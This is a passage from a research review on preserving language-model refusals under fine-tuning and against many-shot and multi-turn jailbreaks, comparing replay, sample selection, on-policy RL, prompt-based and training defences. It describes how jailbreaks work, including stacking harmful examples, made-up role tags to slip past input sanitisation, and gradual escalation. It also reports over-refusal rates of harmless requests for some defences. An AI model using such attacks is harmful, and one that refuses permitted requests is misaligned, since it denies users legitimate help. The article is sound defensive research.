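DER's main drawback was over-refusal. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, models trained with DER refused harmless requests that looked harmful 14.4% of the time after maths training, 8.9% after sentiment training and 16.1% after code training. Models trained with LwF refused at most 3.0% of these requests. Ordinary fine-tuning left the model complying with nearly everything, so it refused only about 1%. The comparison leaves out the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, so DER may have preserved an existing tendency to over-refuse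 instead of creating one. DER stored only harmful requests, although half of the original safety data was harmless requests that looked harmful. Storing some of those too might have reduced over-refusal.

### Leaving out the examples that do the damage

A company could also protect refusals by fine-tuning on only some of the customer's data. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied which harmless examples weaken refusals most. They measured the length of each example's gradient, which shows how strongly training on that example changes the weights. They then fine-tuned models on sets of 3,000 examples, chosen in different ways from Dolly, a collection of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers.

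For Qwen-2.5-7B, attack success rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, to 12.7% with randomly selected examples, and to 5.8% with examples whose gradients were near the median. The three selections ranked the same way for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The large gradients tended to come from examples whose format differed from what the safety-trained model would have written, such as questions with very short answers that the model would have answered at greater length. After training on these examples, the models' outputs were also closer to those of the original pretrained models. Bach and colleagues take this as a sign that such examples reverse the changes from safety training.

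Their method applies this during training. From each batch, it discards examples with an unusually high or low loss, measures the gradients of the rest, and keeps the 20% of the batch whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. It needs no refusals and no copy of the earlier model, but it increases computation by 51%.

They tested it on four tasks in sequence: general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four stages, in percent.

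| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| Selection near the median gradient | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Some of the benefit comes from training on less data, as the random selection shows, but most of it doesn't. Clipping large gradients to a fixed limit left the rate for Qwen2.5 at 31.2%, so the problem isn't just that some steps are too big. Choosing the smallest gradients was safer still, with rates of 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%, but lowered task performance by one or two points.

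EWC's protection was again uneven, and it did little for LLaMA. Bach and colleagues say that it made LLaMA less safe, but their main results show a slight improvement, from 44.2% to 40.2%. On HarmBench, a different set of attacks, the rate was 31.0% with EWC and 27.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, but this difference is well within the variation they report. Bach and colleagues also tried penalising differences from the safety-trained model's outputs, which barely helped on any of the three models. LwF is based on the same idea, so its good results on harmless data look less general.

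### Training on the model's own replies

Correct, harmless demonstrations can cause forgetting partly because a model learns their style along with their content. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves this for a simple classifier, where fitting the style of a new task shifts decisions it had already learned. The finding fits Bach and colleagues' observation about mismatched formats, and suggests that letting the model write its own training examples may reduce forgetting.

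Researchers call such data on-policy. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses it because it rewards replies the model wrote itself. Suppose a model has three possible replies to a question, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and only the last two are correct. RL can reward both correct replies, and the always-correct model closest to the original keeps their ratio, at 75% and 25%. Supervised training on demonstrations that all use the third reply pushes its probability towards 100%, which changes the model much more without making it more accurate than the 75/25 split.

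*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (RL) on Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on general-knowledge questions raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on those questions by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. RL raised the score on the questions by 14.6 points without lowering the average on the other tasks. Those other tasks included two safety tests, but the published averages combine them with maths and other skills, so they don't show how much RL helped preserve refusals.

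The researchers then looked for the cause. RL usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference in most cases. A model trained with a simpler RL algorithm learned less but forgot about as little. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new examples before each pass over the data. Examples that the model had written only once, before training began, weren't enough. These results suggest that fresh on-policy data is the main reason.

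Researchers disagree about why RL reduces forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) predicted forgetting from the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the original ones. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. In the small experiment, a model trained with supervision on labels chosen to minimise this divergence forgot even less than one trained with RL, so the benefit isn't unique to RL. But Chen, Razin and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes an RL model that kept more of its old skills than a supervised one even though its outputs had moved further.

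RL doesn't always have the advantage either. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a supervised Qwen3 model, trained on demonstrations from a larger Qwen3 model, beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a science test outside its training data. A Gemma model trained on the same demonstrations forgot far more, so part of the forgetting depends on how unfamiliar the examples are to the model.

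Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested models on five sets of unsafe requests before and after training on maths or code. Supervised training raised the share of harmful replies by about 25 percentage points on average, while RL lowered it by about 3.

The two supervised models in that comparison were public ones trained on different data from the RL models, so the data could explain some of the gap. One model in the RL average, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had no safety training. Before RL, it gave harmful replies to 62.6% of the requests in the largest set, which left plenty of room for improvement. In a safety-trained model with 32 billion parameters, the rate of harmful replies on the same set rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after RL. RL probably still weakened refusals much less than supervised training did, but it did not fully preserve them in every model.

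Cho and colleagues also prove when RL should leave safety unchanged. At the best solution to their training objective, each kind of reply has its original probability multiplied by e^(g/β) and then rescaled, where g is its chance of earning the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If safe and unsafe replies are equally likely to earn the reward, the balance between them stays the same. RL on maths is fairly safe because whether an answer is correct has little to do with refusing. The guarantee no longer holds when the reward favours harm. If 99% of replies are safe at first, but every unsafe reply earns the reward and no safe one does, the safe share falls to 93% with β at 0.5 and to below 1% with β at 0.1.

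On-policy data can also improve replay. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) replays replies that the model wrote itself. On a sequence of tasks, ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered scores on earlier tasks by an average of 13.93 points. On-policy replay reduced the drop to 0.65 points with a 10% replay budget and 2.29 points with a 1% budget. These tasks did not test refusals, but the results suggest that a company should store refusals that the model wrote itself.

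### How a hostile context compares with harmful training data

If reading examples were like training on them, a hostile context would correspond to a dataset in which every example is harmful. Alssum and colleagues tested only up to 30% harmful examples. LwF had failed by that point, and A-GEM had weakened badly at 10%. DER still worked at 30%, but the other 70% of its training data was maths problems, which don't encourage compliance with harmful requests. DER's rates rose gradually, from 0.5% to 2.3%, 3.5% and 4.8%, but it would be unwise to extrapolate them to a fully harmful dataset, because LwF's reported rates were flat until they jumped by more than 50 points.

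The reasons the other two approaches work don't apply when every example in the dataset is harmful. Selecting examples near the median gradient works by avoiding unusual ones, but here the median example is harmful too. On-policy training works because the model writes the replies itself, but a safety-trained model would almost never write the replies found in a hostile context. In simulations by Chen, Razin and colleagues, even RL began to cause forgetting when the target was far from anything the model already did.

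Alssum and colleagues also tested each harmful request without examples in the prompt. Their results show whether fine-tuning damaged the model's refusals, but not how many hostile examples those refusals could withstand. A separate test is needed to learn whether protecting refusals against fine-tuning gives any protection against hostile examples, or vice versa.

DER is the obvious candidate to adapt for prompts, but only the text of its stored refusals would transfer. A developer could place the refusals in the prompt, where no loss would compare the model's logits with the stored ones, and the model would read each refusal once instead of returning to it throughout training. The prompt version would therefore be closer to SafeInstr than to DER.

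## Can refusal examples in the prompt do the work of replay?

Refusal examples in a prompt can restore refusals in a hostile context, but in the clearest test, a single example worked well only at the end of the prompt. This is hard to explain if the examples act like replay, which mixes stored refusals into training.

### Fixed refusals at the start

In-context defence puts the same few refusals at the start of every prompt. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested it with one or two examples in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. Each example paired a harmful request with the refusal that Vicuna-7B, an early open model, gave when asked directly.

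The defence worked well against some attacks that don't use examples. One kind uses an automated search to find a string of text that weakens refusals, then adds it to the prompt. Including two refusal examples in the prompt cut the success rate of strings developed on other models from 60% to 4% against Vicuna. When the search targeted the defended prompt itself, average success on three models fell only from 65% to 40%. The defence barely changed ordinary performance.

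Harmful examples were harder to counter. The table gives attack success for Vicuna when the refusals came first and the harmful examples followed.

| Harmful examples | No refusals | One refusal | Two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 45% | 38% | 36% |
| 10 | 87% | 59% | 56% |

The theory that Wei and colleagues offer is a version of the Bayesian account. They treat the model as a mixture of a harmful distribution, with weight λ, and a safe one. Each harmful example multiplies the odds of the harmful distribution by at least e^Δ. To bring the expected harmfulness of a reply within ε of the harmful distribution's, this many harmful examples are enough:

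(1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

For refusals and the safe distribution, the formula uses 1 − λ instead of λ. If λ is one in a million, ε is 0.01 and each example doubles the odds in its own direction, the formula gives 28 harmful examples but only 8 refusals, because a safety-trained model is already close to the safe distribution.

However, the formula assumes that all the examples are of one kind. If a prompt contains both refusals and harmful examples, and each doubles the odds in its own direction, one refusal cancels one harmful example. An attacker would then only need to add two more harmful examples to offset two refusals.

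Anil and colleagues tried the defence on a larger scale. Putting 20 refusals before 205 harmful examples lowered attack success on requests involving deception from 61% to only 54%. Dark experience replay did far better with a similar ratio, keeping attack success at 3.5% with 50 stored refusals and 500 harmful training examples. The comparison is rough, because the models and tests differed and most of the training data in the replay experiment was harmless maths.

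Refusal examples can also interfere with other safeguards. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, added three refusals to two safety system prompts and tested them against six kinds of attack, none of which used a long hostile context. The first prompt described the model as a safe assistant, and the second gave it the task of responding safely. With the first prompt, adding the refusals changed the share of safe replies by between −1.9 and +4.5 percentage points in four models. With the second, the share fell by 10.7 points in Qwen3-8B and 13.6 in Qwen-7B. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-8B became less safe with both prompts, by 13.2 and 15.9 points.

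Wang and colleagues suggest that the added examples draw attention away from the instruction. They infer this from the safety scores without measuring attention, but it is possible, since softmax weights must sum to one.

### Refusals that match the request

Safety context retrieval chooses refusal examples separately for each prompt. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) starts with a store of 50,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. An embedding model turns each request into a vector, so similar requests have similar vectors. When a user sends a query, the system finds the four closest stored requests and adds them and their refusals to the prompt, along with an instruction to answer safely. Developers can respond to a new kind of attack by adding refusals for it to the store, without retraining the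 model.

Against 50 harmful examples, this lowered average attack success on three models from 45.4% to 7.4%, while fixed refusals lowered it to 20.3%. The rates behind the 7.4% average ranged from 0.5% for Llama-3.1-8B to 14.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Refusal examples seem to work better when they match the attack. A different attack succeeded 53.4% of the time without a defence. Ordinary fixed refusals lowered the rate to 40.6%, fixed refusals written for another attack lowered it to 42.5%, and retrieval lowered it to 20.4%. Similarly, Berczi and colleagues found that counter-evidence worked only when it carried the same tag as the question.

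The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching, though. The retrieved refusals came with their own safety instruction, and both were in the same message as the user's query. If the 50 harmful examples were earlier turns of the conversation, the refusals came after them, and that later position may have helped too.

Average scores on maths and general knowledge barely changed. However, Chen, Wei and colleagues didn't test the system on harmless requests that look harmful, which are most likely to retrieve closely matching refusals. The system also needed 29 GB of extra graphics memory for the embedding model and raised the time for a general-knowledge test from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds.

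### One refusal at the end

SafeEnd puts a single fixed safety example, S*, after the user's request. The model reads the hostile context C, then the request x, then S*, and then writes its reply. S* is a question about getting past security checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues designed SafeEnd on the theory that harmful examples act as implicit fine-tuning and that a safety example could counteract this effect. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench with 32 harmful examples, as judged by Llama Guard 3. MUSE, one of the defences they compared with SafeEnd, fine-tunes the model on safe replies to multi-turn attacks, so they tested MUSE only on the open models.

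| Model | No defence | In-context defence | MUSE | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 25.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | not tested | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | not tested | 4.2% |

SafeEnd also reduced the success rate of two attacks that escalate over several turns to 0.0% for all four models on both sets of harmful requests. Without SafeEnd, one of these attacks succeeded against GPT-4o every time on the second set.

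The position of the refusal example strongly affected attack success. For Llama on HarmBench, the attack success rate was 58.0% with the example at the start, 42.5% in the middle of the harmful examples and 4.2% at the end.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because the published figures conflict on how many examples produced the undefended rates for Llama and Qwen. Those rates may come from longer prompts. If so, the undefended rate at 32 examples would be 22.0% for Qwen, not 39.5%, and below 63.5% for Llama, so Llama's 58.0% with the refusal example at the start might be no improvement. Either way, the refusal example worked much better at the end than at the start.

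SafeEnd had little effect on ordinary use. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell from 78.1% to 77.8%, and its average over seven tests fell from 33.9 to 33.6. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, its refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, compared with 28.0% after MUSE training. Qwen's refusals on a second set of harmless requests rose from 1.6% to 3.2%. None of these tests put a hostile context before the harmless request, so they don't show whether the models would still answer harmless requests after one.

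### Why the stated mechanism can't be right

Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain SafeEnd with an equation for the change in the model's activation at the request:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

The first term is the drift that the harmful examples cause, and the second is a correction from the safety example. But in a causal transformer, the usual design for language models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first layer's activations at the request therefore depend only on C and x. Each later layer computes its activations at the request from the previous layer's activations at the request and earlier positions, so these also depend only on C and x.

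Text after the request can't change these activations, so ΔZ_safe(x) is exactly zero when the example comes at the end. It can be nonzero only when the example comes before the request, and the defence barely worked in that position.

The equation could be fixed by applying it to the position where the reply begins, which comes after the safety example. But it would still be a sum, so the order of its terms wouldn't matter. The theory also uses gradients at the safety-trained weights. A model that already refuses has little to learn from another refusal, so the gradient from that refusal should be small. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that it is unusually large, but they don't measure it.

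In the earlier one-weight model, for example, the weight starts at −1, which means refusing, and an output above zero means complying. We then add 32 harmful examples labelled +1 and one refusal labelled −1, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Position of the refusal | Contributions summed | One step per example | One step per example, refusal step five times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.40 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
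| Middle | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| End | 5.40 | 0.74 | −0.03 |

In the summed version, the refusal example contributes nothing at any position, because the starting weight already gives the right answer. Taking one step per example makes later examples count for more, but an ordinary step at the end is too small to restore refusal. The final column reproduces the general pattern of SafeEnd's results. So the effect of position rules out a simple sum but not every kind of gradient learning. But the sequential version needs an unusually large step for refusals, and there are simpler explanations for the effect.

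### Recency, copying or a different question

The model may simply give more weight to whatever it read last. Dai and Patel found such a bias when they changed the order of harmful and harmless examples. But a late position doesn't generally make examples more useful. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved the same block of five examples around the prompt for ten open models. Accuracy was usually highest with the examples at the start, although some large models did better on some tasks with the examples after the query. On question-answering tasks, moving the examples after the query changed more than 30% of answers without improving accuracy. Text after a query can evidently change the answer without teaching the model anything about the task.

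Copying could also explain the result. With SafeEnd, the last reply in the prompt is a refusal, and the model may repeat it. Replacing the refusal with a harmless answer of the same length would help test this. If attack success still fell, the refusal's content couldn't be the main cause.

A third possibility is that the model isn't answering the harmful request. Chen, Zhang and colleagues specify the order of the parts but not how they labelled the speakers. If S* is a separate exchange, request x never receives a reply, and the most recent question is the one about security checks. The model might refuse that question again or ask what else the user wants. Either reply would count as a success for the defence, because the attack success rate measures only whether the reply was harmful.

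The maths results count against the idea that the model always ignores x. Llama solved 77.8% of the problems with SafeEnd, so, assuming the researchers appended the example in the same way, it must usually have responded to the maths problem instead of the security question. But it might behave differently after 32 exchanges in which every question gets an immediate answer. A direct check, which the reported tests don't include, would be to put a harmless question after a hostile context, append S* and see whether the model answers the question.

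An earlier experiment shows that a refusal example may not be necessary. Anil and colleagues put a written warning before the harmful examples and a short reminder after the final request, telling the model to reply only if doing so didn't conflict with its principles. This lowered attack success from 61% to 2% without any example refusals. They used both texts together, so the result doesn't show how much the final reminder contributed. But it makes a reminder the obvious comparison for SafeEnd, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested only against other defences.

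### What is left when the examples are removed

SafeEnd's example comes from *Safety at One Shot* (2026), which used it in fine-tuning. Training on a single safety example restored refusals in models damaged by harmful fine-tuning, regardless of how many harmful examples those models had been trained on. The training took only a few passes and changed the weights, so the models no longer needed the example in their prompts.

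With SafeEnd, the operator has to add the refusal example to every prompt, after the user's text. That is easy for a company that runs the model on its own servers. It takes about 0.05 seconds with 64 harmful examples and doesn't require access to the weights. With the refusal example added, attack success stayed at or below 4.2% for Llama and 3.5% for Qwen as the number of harmful examples rose to 256. But SafeEnd doesn't change the model's own slope and intercept, so anyone who runs an open model without the refusal example gets no extra resistance.

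## Can training on hostile contexts make refusals hold?

Training on hostile contexts can make refusals hold in prompts about as long as those used in training, but researchers disagree about whether it helps in much longer ones. Continual learning offers two ways to do this training. The first is to rehearse refusals after hostile examples, where the model tends to fail. The second is to use distillation to train the model to respond after hostile examples as it would without them. Both change the weights, so unlike SafeEnd, they don't require an operator to add anything to the prompt.

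Protection stored outside the prompt may also last longer. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a safety system prompt worked well in short contexts but became worse than no system prompt as the context grew. Steering the model's activations towards refusal at every token kept working.

### Rehearsal that changed only the intercept

Anil and colleagues tracked how the power law changed during ordinary alignment training. Both supervised training and reinforcement learning (RL) made harmful replies less likely when the prompt contained no examples. But adding examples still weakened resistance as quickly as before, so a long enough prompt would overcome the gain.

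They then trained on hostile contexts directly. The example questions, example answers and final request could each be harmless or harmful, giving eight combinations, but the final reply was always harmless. Training prompts had one to ten examples, and test prompts up to 30. Supervised training again raised the intercept but left the slope for harmful examples largely unchanged. When the examples contained harmless answers, adding more examples no longer made a harmless reply more likely, because the model had already learned to give one.

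RL gave the same result. To train a smaller version of Claude 2.0, the researchers replaced the usual safety prompts with hostile contexts of up to ten examples and penalised harmful replies. Making hostile contexts up to half of the training prompts made no qualitative difference and didn't noticeably shift K, the level below which resistance never falls. On the Bayesian account, this training lowered the prior odds of complying without changing how much evidence each example provided.

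Combining the examples with another kind of attack can also bring the intercept back down, which is one reason Anil and colleagues doubt that raising it is a lasting defence.

### Rehearsal that flattened the slope

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They updated all the model's weights in one pass over about 4,000 training examples.

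Some of these were hostile contexts, in which an assistant either answered 8 to 49 harmful questions or insulted the user 8 to 65 times. Each ended with an appropriate reply, such as a refusal. The loss covered only this final reply, so the model was not trained to produce the earlier harmful ones. Half of the hostile contexts used the model's standard role tags, which mark whether the user or the assistant is speaking. The other half placed the whole fake conversation inside the user's message, with made-up tags. Attackers need made-up tags if the company running the model strips the standard ones from users' text, a precaution called input sanitisation.

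The rest of the data was ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles that the model had to solve by learning from examples. Ackerman and Panickssery included these to preserve its conversational ability and in-context learning.

The table shows results on new prompts. Each slope is the change in the logarithm of resistance when the number of examples doubles, so a negative slope means resistance falls as examples are added. The last two columns give the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate when the prompts were longest (48 examples for most sets).

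| Test set | Slope before training, made-up tags | Slope after, made-up tags | Slope after, standard tags | Appropriate replies before, standard tags | Appropriate replies after, standard tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | −0.022 | −0.013 | −0.011 | 56% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, second source | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful questions, third source | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 79% | 96% |
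| Insults, same source as training | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 4% | 100% |

With standard tags, the slopes after training were significantly flatter than the original model's on all four sets. On three sets they were close to zero or slightly positive, so additional examples no longer weakened resistance. A slope remained on the fourth set, but unfamiliar content can't explain it because the model had trained on that set's source.

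Sanitisation helped even without training. When attackers had to use made-up tags, the untrained model replied appropriately at least 99% of the time on the three sets of harmful questions. On insults, it did so only 27% of the time, compared with 99% after training.

For the first set, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated how many examples it would take to make the trained model fail. They judged that harmful replies begin to appear when resistance, averaged over the tokens of the reply, drops to about 1. Extending the fitted line to that level gave roughly 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They say this is four times the model's context window of 8,192 tokens. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested the same model with 256 harmful examples, so a prompt with that many may be feasible. The estimate also assumes that the slope stays the same far beyond the 48 examples tested.

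### What a flat slope can hide

The slopes are less informative than the replies. With made-up tags, the slope was −0.013 both for the untrained model on insults and for the trained model on the first set of harmful questions. But the untrained model replied appropriately to 27% of the insult prompts, and the trained model to 98% of the harmful questions.

This is partly because the measure averages over a whole reply, while refusal depends mostly on how the reply begins. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that safety training changes a model's output almost entirely in the first few tokens. Suppose a harmful reply has 200 tokens, and each token after the first has a negative log-likelihood of 1. If examples lower the first token's value from 10 to 2, its probability rises from 0.005% to 14%, but the average over the whole reply falls only about 4%,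 from 1.045 to 1.005. The line can therefore stay nearly flat while the model starts to comply much more often.

The 48-example test doesn't have this problem, because it judges replies the model actually wrote. It is the better evidence that the training worked, at least up to 48 examples.

The training had few measurable downsides. On OR-Bench, which includes harmless requests that look harmful, the trained model refused fewer harmless requests than before and at least as many harmful ones. It did as well as before on a task that required learning from examples to label the digits in a string of ones and zeros as odd or even. This is encouraging, but it may not extend to other kinds of in-context learning, because the training data also included number puzzles.

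Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, did not change significantly. But in direct comparisons of ordinary chats, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the trained model's 22%. The trained model used fewer lists and explained less. Ackerman and Panickssery expect a larger and more varied set of harmless conversations to fix this.

### Why do the two results disagree?

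The clearest difference between the two studies is the length of the training prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery trained and tested on similar numbers of examples, while Anil and colleagues tested on up to three times as many as they had used in training. But failure on longer prompts can't be the whole explanation. On a logarithmic axis, the distance from one to ten examples is about two thirds of the distance from one to 30, so most of the line would have been flat if training had flattened the curve across the prompt lengths it covered.

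Length could still matter because it affects what the model has to learn. Suppose each harmful example doubles the odds of compliance, and training requires those odds to stay below one in a thousand. With at most ten examples, prior odds of about one in a million are low enough, so the model can meet the requirement without changing how it responds to each example. With 49 examples, the prior odds would have to be about one in 6 × 10^17, and learning to give harmful examples less weight may be easier than lowering the prior that far. This would explain both results, but neither experiment tested it.

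Ackerman and Panickssery offer a different explanation. They attribute their success to the made-up tags, and write that without them the trained model didn't generalise beyond its training set. Training on varied formats may well help a model resist formats it hasn't seen. But it doesn't as easily explain why the slope in Anil and colleagues' experiment stayed the same on the combinations of harmful examples and requests used in training.

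The choice of loss is another possible explanation. Ackerman and Panickssery trained only on the final reply. Anil and colleagues write that training raised the probability of all their examples, which could mean the final replies or the whole conversations. Training on whole conversations would also teach the model to produce harmful replies after other harmful replies, which could preserve the slope. But when Ackerman and Panickssery added the fake assistant's harmful replies to the loss in a separate experiment, the slopes became even flatter. They abandoned this approach because the model might have been learning to behave badly.

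Model size may matter too, since in-context learning was faster in the larger models that Anil and colleagues tested, and Llama-3.1-8B is fairly small. Anil and colleagues also sum the loss over a reply's tokens instead of averaging it, but this probably doesn't matter much, because dividing by length mostly moves a line on a log-log plot up or down without changing its slope.

One way to settle the dispute would be to train copies of one model, some on up to ten examples and others on up to 49, with and without made-up tags, and test all of them on several hundred. The evidence so far shows that training can flatten the slope, so Anil and colleagues' result isn't a general limit on fine-tuning, but nobody has shown that the flat part extends far beyond the training range.

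### Distilling the model's behaviour without the context

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the original. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) call the original the clean prompt and the altered version the wrapped prompt. The wrapper might be a role-play scenario or a long list of harmless requests that hides the harmful one. The researchers kept only the cases where the model refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one.

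They tested two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on outputs. The model first replies to the clean prompt, then trains to produce that same reply to the wrapped one. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on internal states. It minimises

average of ‖h_θ(wrapped prompt) − h_initial(clean prompt)‖²

Here h is the activation vector after a given layer, θ is the weights being trained, and the initial model stays frozen. The average covers every layer, but only the closing tokens that both prompts share. Training on all positions was unstable.

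ACT's loss is almost the same as that of learning without forgetting (LwF), which also penalises the squared distance from an earlier model's hidden states. But LwF gives both models the same prompt, which would be harmful with a hostile context. In the one-weight picture, suppose the safety-trained model outputs −1 (refusing) for a request alone and 0.5 (complying) after hostile examples. LwF would train the new model to keep the output at 0.5, which preserves the failure, while ACT would train it to move back to −1.

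During training, ACT also records what the model would have computed without the examples, which is needed to cancel their effect. After training, the new weights should cancel the effect without a second run on the clean prompt.

BCT is closer to the original LwF, which matched predictions, but BCT trains the model to copy one written reply instead of the full set of token probabilities. If the wrapper were a hostile context, BCT would be very similar to Ackerman and Panickssery's training. The main difference would be that the model writes its own refusals, while their refusals came from a dataset.

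The table gives results for two Google models, in percent. The researchers measured attack success on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests that they wrapped in various ways. The harmless requests come from WildJailbreak and look like attacks.

| Training | Gemini 2.5 Flash: attack success | Gemini 2.5 Flash: harmless requests answered | Gemma 3 27B: attack success | Gemma 3 27B: harmless requests answered |
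|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 98.1 | 76.4 | 97.1 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 73.1 | 11.0 | 89.4 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 95.2 | 56.3 | 100.0 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 3.5 | 63.8 | 5.6 | 76.2 |
| An older model's replies | 11.2 | 87.5 | 6.1 | 69.9 |

BCT prevented far more attacks than ACT, but after BCT Gemini refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues didn't try to limit over-refusal in these runs, and they expect that mixing harmless requests into the training data would reduce it. The test had only 105 harmless requests, so small differences mean little. Training on the model's own replies, as BCT does, didn't always help, since Gemini answered more harmless requests after training on an older model's replies.

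BCT and ACT seem to work differently inside the model. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart while making the replies more alike. The two methods were about equally effective against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer.

In later work on reasoning models, ACT resisted attacks better than BCT, reversing the earlier ranking. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained five models on about 100 pairs of prompts each, then trained an attacker against each defended model. ACT kept the attacker's success rate near zero on three models. BCT was much less reliable, although the two methods did about equally well on GPT-OSS-20B. Models trained with ACT scored a few points lower than those trained with BCT on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

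Shah and colleagues also found that ACT's protection was roughly a fixed shift in the activations just before the reply begins. Adding that shift to an undefended model made it refuse, and subtracting it from a defended one made it comply. This is a reason for caution about hostile contexts, because when Bigelow and colleagues steered a model with a fixed vector, it needed more examples to adopt a persona, but the examples continued to add up. If ACT works the same way, it might raise the intercept without changing the slope.

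Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, combined consistency training with on-policy data. The model in training writes a reply to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy that sees only the clean prompt scores each token of it. Training then lowers

log P_new(token | wrapped prompt) − log P_frozen(token | clean prompt)

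on average. Both models also see the reply up to that token. Because the frozen copy supplies probabilities and not just a finished text, this is closer to the original LwF than BCT is.

Against a trained attacker, models using this method refused nearly 99% of new harmful requests. The figures for BCT conflict, because 87% is its average defence rate in the abstract but the attacker's success rate in the introduction. BCT also damaged other abilities, lowering the score on a maths test by 28 points. On-policy training avoided most of this damage, which agrees with the earlier finding that models forget less when they train on text they have just written.

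None of these three studies reports a test with hundreds of fake exchanges. Extending consistency training to that case would require a second type of training pair, in which the examples are harmless and the target is the original model's reply with those examples in place. Without such pairs, the model would learn to always reply as though the examples were absent, and it would lose in-context learning.

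### Training against gradual attacks

Another line of work trains on conversations in which an attacker approaches a harmful request gradually and the model writes its own earlier replies.

In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) alternately trained an attacking model and a defending model over three rounds, using conversations of at most five exchanges. When the defender gave a harmful reply, the researchers wrote a safer version, continued the conversation from each version, and scored how it ended. The defender then learned to prefer replies that led to better endings. A penalty kept it close to its version from the previous round. The penalty resembles distillation, but the reference model changes each round, so small shifts can accumulate.

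The final attacker succeeded against Zephyr-7B, an early open model, 74.5% of the time before this training and 23.5% afterwards. Two kinds of attack that the training hadn't used also succeeded less often, with rates falling from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%. Guo and colleagues' results table shows fewer false refusals after training, but in the text they report an increase of 5.62%.

In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to the final reply of successful attacks and to earlier turns from which attacks often succeeded. On Llama-3-8B, their own attack's success rate fell from 36.0% to 3.5% with ordinary DPO and to 1.5% when training included the earlier turns. Qwen2.5-7B remained vulnerable, as the rate fell from 78.5% to 54.5% with ordinary DPO and to 47.5% with the earlier turns included. The benefit seems to extend partly to hostile contexts, since MUSE training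 more than halved many-shot attack success on both open models in the SafeEnd tests.

Ma and colleagues retrained several of these methods on the same data, which makes them easier to compare. They also introduced ShallowDefend, in which the model assesses the user's intent, writes a decision to comply or refuse, and replies. RL rewards the decision on the last turn. One version scores that decision with a simple rule, which is possible because the researchers know which conversations are harmful, and the other uses a separate model as judge. The table shows the average share of safe replies on five attack sets and the share of harmless XSTest requests that were refused.

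| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: safe replies | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless requests refused | Qwen3-8B: safe replies | Qwen3-8B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 10.0% | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.9% | 14.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
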